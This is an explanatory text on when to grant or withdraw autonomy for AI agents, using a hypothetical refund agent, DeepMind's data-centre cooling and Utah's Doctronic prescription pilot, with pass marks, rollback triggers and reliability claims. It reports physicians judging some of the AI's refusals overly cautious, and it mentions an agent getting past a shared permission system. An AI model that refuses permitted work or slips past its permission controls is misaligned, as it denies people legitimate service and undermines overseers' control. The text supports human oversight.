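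This method needs all five premises of the simpler inference and a demanding sixth, that there is a substantial chance the system has no dangerous fault. The refund agent doesn't meet that condition for ordinary errors, since it makes ten a day. Bishop and colleagues don't expect complex machine-learning systems to meet it either, but they consider it plausible for a simple safety monitor that checks such a system, at least in a controlled environment. The payment service's check on the $100 ceiling is similar to such a monitor and only compares two numbers, so the retailer could reasonably apply the method to that check, but not to the agent.

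Setting the prior probability is a separate problem, and engineers have been badly wrong about it. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and checking.

The method also works only while nothing goes wrong. If a car that should have a serious accident less than once in 100 million kilometres has one in its first 100,000, Bishop and colleagues think a total loss of confidence is appropriate. Similarly, if the payment service lets through a single $101 refund, the retailer can no longer claim that the check is faultless, however many refunds the service handled correctly before.

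## When to lift restrictions and when to restore them

After a month of recommendation-only operation, the retailer will still be paying seven clerks, which gives it a reason to interpret the results favorably. It will judge them more fairly if it decides before the month begins what evidence would be enough to lift the restriction.

### Setting the pass mark

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding how much independence to give an agent. They ask organisations to state the claim they want to demonstrate, the test, the pass mark, the cases and workload, the version tested and how they will treat uncertainty. "Version 3 wrongly grants fewer than 2% of requests under $100, with 95% confidence, in a random sample that a supervisor has rechecked" comes close to meeting this standard, while "The refund agent is accurate enough" would fail it. Cuneo and colleagues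 illustrate the method with a fictional bank and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

The retailer can work out a pass mark from its costs. Reviewing a recommendation is worth the money only if it prevents losses greater than the cost of the review, so there is a break-even point:

*Break-even error rate = cost of a review ÷ (share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error)*

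Suppose a clerk costs $25 an hour, takes three minutes to review a refund, and catches 60% of errors. Each review then costs $1.25, and the break-even error rate is about 5% for refunds averaging $40, 1.4% for refunds of $150, and about 0.1% for refunds of $2,000. The retailer therefore needs to decide separately for each type of action, since an agent that errs 1% of the time is accurate enough to pay small refunds without review, but its error rate is about ten times the break-even rate for the largest ones.

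For small refunds, a maximum error rate of 2% leaves a margin for costs that the formula omits, such as losses to fraudsters who learn what the agent will pay. A supervisor could recheck 1,500 recommendations and pass the agent if no more than 20 are wrong. The agent would pass about nine times in ten if its true error rate were 1%, but less than one time in twenty if it were 2%.

The retailer can set a separate limit of zero for the worst errors, so that the agent fails if it sends even one refund to the wrong person.

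A named person should make the decision and accept the remaining risk in writing. The head of the refunds desk would be a better choice than the manager of the AI project, whose reputation may depend on the agent's success.

### The refund agent's steps

The retailer could plan four steps:

| Step | What the agent may pay alone | Evidence needed to reach this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A satisfactory synthetic test |
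| 2 | Refunds up to $100, $2,000 a day in total | At most 20 errors in 1,500 rechecked recommendations |
| 3 | Refunds up to $100, $10,000 a day in total | At most 20 errors in 1,500 rechecked payments |
| 4 | Refunds up to $100, $2,500 an hour in total | The same again, and a drill showing that staff can stop the agent within four hours, even at weekends |

Step 2 takes about 30 days because the agent pays only 50 refunds a day. The drill matters at step 4 because the agent can then pay every small refund, and a daily limit high enough to cover them all would allow a very large loss. An hourly limit and a four-hour response keep the retailer's maximum loss at $10,000.

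The agent keeps recommending refunds above its limit throughout. Its record on those will probably never justify a higher limit, because its error rate is 1% and the break-even error rate for a $150 refund is only slightly higher. More generally, Cuneo and colleagues note that less independence can be right if it delivers the benefit at lower cost or exposure.

#### Going back

The six agencies' guidance on progressive deployment also covers taking autonomy away after failures, and the retailer should choose the triggers in advance too. At steps 3 and 4, a supervisor might recheck 50 random payments a day, or 350 a week, and move the agent back a step after a week with eight or more errors. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would be moved back by chance in about three weeks out of 100. If the rate tripled, the retailer would have about an 80% chance of catching the increase in the first week.

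If the agent makes a payment above the limit or to the wrong person, it should go straight back to step 1. Any clerk on duty should be able to send it back without asking permission, but only the named manager can lift the restriction. After a bad week, the agent should have to repeat the test for the step it lost, since one good week may be luck.

The retailer also needs enough staff to return to recommendation-only operation. If it dismisses six of its seven clerks after a good quarter, the remaining clerk won't be able to handle 1,000 requests a day. It could instead give some clerks other work and have them handle a few refunds each week so they still know the returns policy.

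### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved an AI system from recommendations to direct control well before today's AI agents existed. Its data centres use a lot of electricity for cooling, and the best settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers depend on the weather and the computers' workload. In July 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that a system trained on past sensor readings had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test. This reduced the data centre's total energy overhead, the electricity used for anything besides computing, by 15%.

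At that stage the system recommended settings and operators applied them. The operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but told DeepMind that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

In August 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. DeepMind described several safeguards:

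- The system discarded actions if it had low confidence in them.
- It checked each remaining action against the operators' list of safety constraints, and the data centre's own control system then checked the instruction against a separate list.
- Operators could end AI control at any time, and the data centre would switch smoothly to its ordinary automatic rules.

Savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. DeepMind acknowledged giving up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. The 40% and 30% figures have different baselines, so we can't tell from them whether direct control saved more energy than recommendations did. Both figures come from the companies that built and used the system.

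The retailer could copy the second check and the tested fallback. But Google's sensors quickly show when a room is getting too hot, while a wrong refund may go unnoticed until a supervisor rechecks it.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All parties had signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year.

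A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

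The system gains authority in three phases. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Utah's later use of the same structure for a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne treatments.

| Phase | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physicians review every renewal before it is issued, for the first 250 patients | A physician approves every prescription before it is issued, for 100 patients |
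| 2 | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, each day, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample each week |

Nolla's first phase is smaller, even though a first prescription usually calls for more judgement than a renewal. One justification is that its app covers only treatments applied to the skin, excludes severe acne and can choose only from pre-approved treatments.

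#### What the agreement leaves open

The agreement fixes the number of patients and lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a physician, but it does not say what results would be good enough. In April 2026, the state said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That condition is sensible, but without a number, the state and the company could interpret the same results differently.

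Another weakness is that a single count of 250 patients covers about 190 drugs. If each patient renewed one prescription, physicians would see fewer than two cases per drug on average, and a vitamin C renewal would count as much as one for the blood thinner apixaban. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, describes a stricter rule of 250 reviewed prescriptions in each drug class. That rule would provide much better evidence, but it isn't in the agreement. Even if there were no failures among 250 patients, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the 3/n rule.

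The state can order changes or end the pilot at any time, for any reason, but the agreement doesn't name an error rate or event that would automatically return the system to an earlier phase.

#### Results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew and called the rest overly cautious.

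The 97% agreement rate is biased upward, because a second opinion could only turn disagreement into agreement. A fairer check would also send a second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved. The remaining 3% weren't necessarily harmful, but that rate would mean 300 doubtful renewals in every 10,000. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

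About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its system and physicians disagreed as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

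Utah has tightened some of the pilot's terms. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical licensing board, lists one drug removed, stricter requirements on health records, and changes to clarify liability. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, with physicians checking the system, so its results can't show how the system performs without them.

#### Objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every decision.

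That answers the objection for phase one but not for the later phases. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gives an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026): blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The AI asks about new conditions, but a patient may not know about an ulcer or think to mention it. A physician reviewing the AI's notes wouldn't learn about the ulcer either, so the physician agreeing with the AI wouldn't show that the renewal was safe.

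The American College of Physicians (2026) also argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to act independently. It worries that reviewing physicians may trust the AI too much, which would inflate the agreement rate. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems.

### A claim with four parts

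"The agent is 99% reliable" is hard to test if nobody says what the agent was doing at the time. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard form for such claims. Their paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Each claim would name four things, shown here for the refund agent at step 2:

- **The autonomy level:** the agent pays without approval, within fixed limits.
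- **The setting:** it handles refund requests from private customers for goods bought online.
- **The permitted and prohibited actions:** it may read orders and refund the original card, but may not change a customer's email address.
- **The controls:** the payment service enforces the $100 and $2,000 limits, and a supervisor rechecks every payment.

The retailer can test each part of the claim. It can attempt a $101 refund, send the agent a request from outside its setting, or check whether the agent's credentials would let it change an email address. If the agent fails a safety requirement, the retailer cannot make the claim, even if average performance is high.

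The autonomy levels run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts within enforced limits and nobody approves individual actions. At T2, a person approves every material action, and at T3, a person steps in only when the agent asks for help. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what its reviewers do rather than by its settings. If approval logs show that clerks accept everything by reflex, an agent set up for T2 counts as T3. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking for this with approval times, rates of editing and rejection, and planted errors.

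Hsu and colleagues also distinguish three levels of evidence by who checked the claim. At the first, the organisation only describes its own set-up. At the second, it runs its own tests on the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs them. The five-month results from Utah were closest to self-testing, and an independent review would move them up a level.

The form would help a buyer compare two suppliers' claims, and it would stop a retailer from using evidence about $40 refunds to justify $2,000 ones. But it records which limits an organisation has chosen, not whether they are wise. The draft also doesn't yet show that organisations using the form have fewer failures.

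### Changes that void earlier evidence

Under the MLCommons proposal, a claim lapses after a set period or when something important changes, whichever comes first. A new setting, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control or a change of model can void it. Smaller changes might require repeating only some of the tests.

A new model version may make fewer errors overall but different ones. Suppose the old version never confused store credit with cash, and the new one does so once in 500 refunds. The retailer can't rely on the old version's clean record to predict how the new one will handle store credit. It can ask its supplier to keep the old version available while the new one runs in shadow mode, then start the new version at step 2.

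A new tool changes how much harm an error can cause. If the retailer lets the agent order replacements from the warehouse, a misjudged claim that once cost $40 could now cost the retailer a $450 coffee machine. None of the earlier evidence covers the new action, even if the agent's judgement is as good as before.

A new customer group gives the same agent different cases to handle. The retailer might start selling to hotels, which return 30 kettles at a time and quote their own contract terms. The evidence about private customers remains valid, so the retailer can leave the agent at step 4 for them and start it at step 1 for hotels.

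If Doctronic made its system less cautious, Utah would need to restart its count of 250 patients from the date of the change, even though the change might help patients who were refused for no good reason. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more after physicians called 31% of its refusals overly cautious. The 91% agreement rate was measured on the more cautious system, and the extra approvals would be the borderline cases that system passed to physicians.

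If 40 agents on a software platform rely on the same permission system and one gets past it, Hsu and colleagues would void the claims for all 40. They also mention a stricter option, in which every claim expires after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it. The retailer could apply this to the agent's authority, so that the agent returns to step 1 if nobody has rechecked its payments for a week.

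### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

If 900 of the day's requests are for less than $100, reviewing them costs $1,125 and, at a 1% error rate, prevents $216 of losses. Keeping the refund agent at step 1 therefore costs the retailer about $900 a day, or $27,000 a month.

If the retailer lifts the restriction and the true error rate is 8%, it loses about $600 a day more than if it had kept the reviews. For small, capped refunds, waiting too long can cost more per day than releasing a rather bad agent. This is a good argument for short trials where the limits are tight and someone is watching for a sudden fault. The argument doesn't apply to blood thinners, because saving physicians' time can't make up for a fatal bleed.

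Waiting to lift restrictions can also weaken human review, since reviewers tend to pay less attention after a long run of correct proposals. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent acting alone within well-tested limits may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person to step in.

In medicine, delay also disadvantages patients. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, argues that the pilot addresses real problems: many patients can't easily reach or afford a physician, and renewals add unpaid work to clinicians' heavy load. But patients can already get renewals during phase one, so keeping the physicians' review mostly costs Doctronic money and takes some of patients' time. The benefits of moving to the next phase are also uncertain. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of them, partly because it had scheduled most measurements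 of benefits for later phases.

Commercial pressure favors lifting restrictions sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders said at launch they hoped to expand to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, if the system proved safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch and was mostly taking the company's word. In response to similar concerns, the state said it has no financial interest in the outcome. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has since brought in outside evaluators for its health pilots.

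An organisation can also lift an agent's restrictions too early because of a lucky run, even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose the retailer decides to lift the $2,000 daily limit after the first week without an error. At 350 refunds a week and an error rate of 1%, the agent has only a 3% chance of getting through any given week without an error, but about a 30% chance of doing so at least once in 12 weeks. If staff notice only 30% of its errors, it has about an 80% chance of a week with no noticed errors within the first month. The retailer can avoid this problem by rechecking a fixed number of cases, provided it doesn't keep restarting the count until the agent succeeds.

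### Actions that never pass to the agent

Some restrictions should never be lifted. Utah's agreement excludes controlled substances in every phase, however well the system performs with other drugs. The American College of Physicians goes further and holds that AI should support clinicians' decisions and never replace them.

Those who hold the college's view object partly on grounds of accountability, and better accuracy wouldn't resolve that objection. A physician who renews the wrong drug can lose their licence, but an AI system has no licence. Utah has also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, although patients can still sue the company.

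For other actions, the evidence would take too long to collect. If the retailer receives two requests a day for refunds near $2,000, it needs about four years to see 3,000 of them. Even if the agent made no errors, that would be just enough to show that its error rate is below the break-even point of 0.1%. The retailer will probably have changed the model several times by then, and each change would restart the count. Meanwhile, having a clerk review the two requests costs $2.50 a day.

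The retailer should also never let the agent approve its own move to the next step, just as the agent may not change its own permissions.
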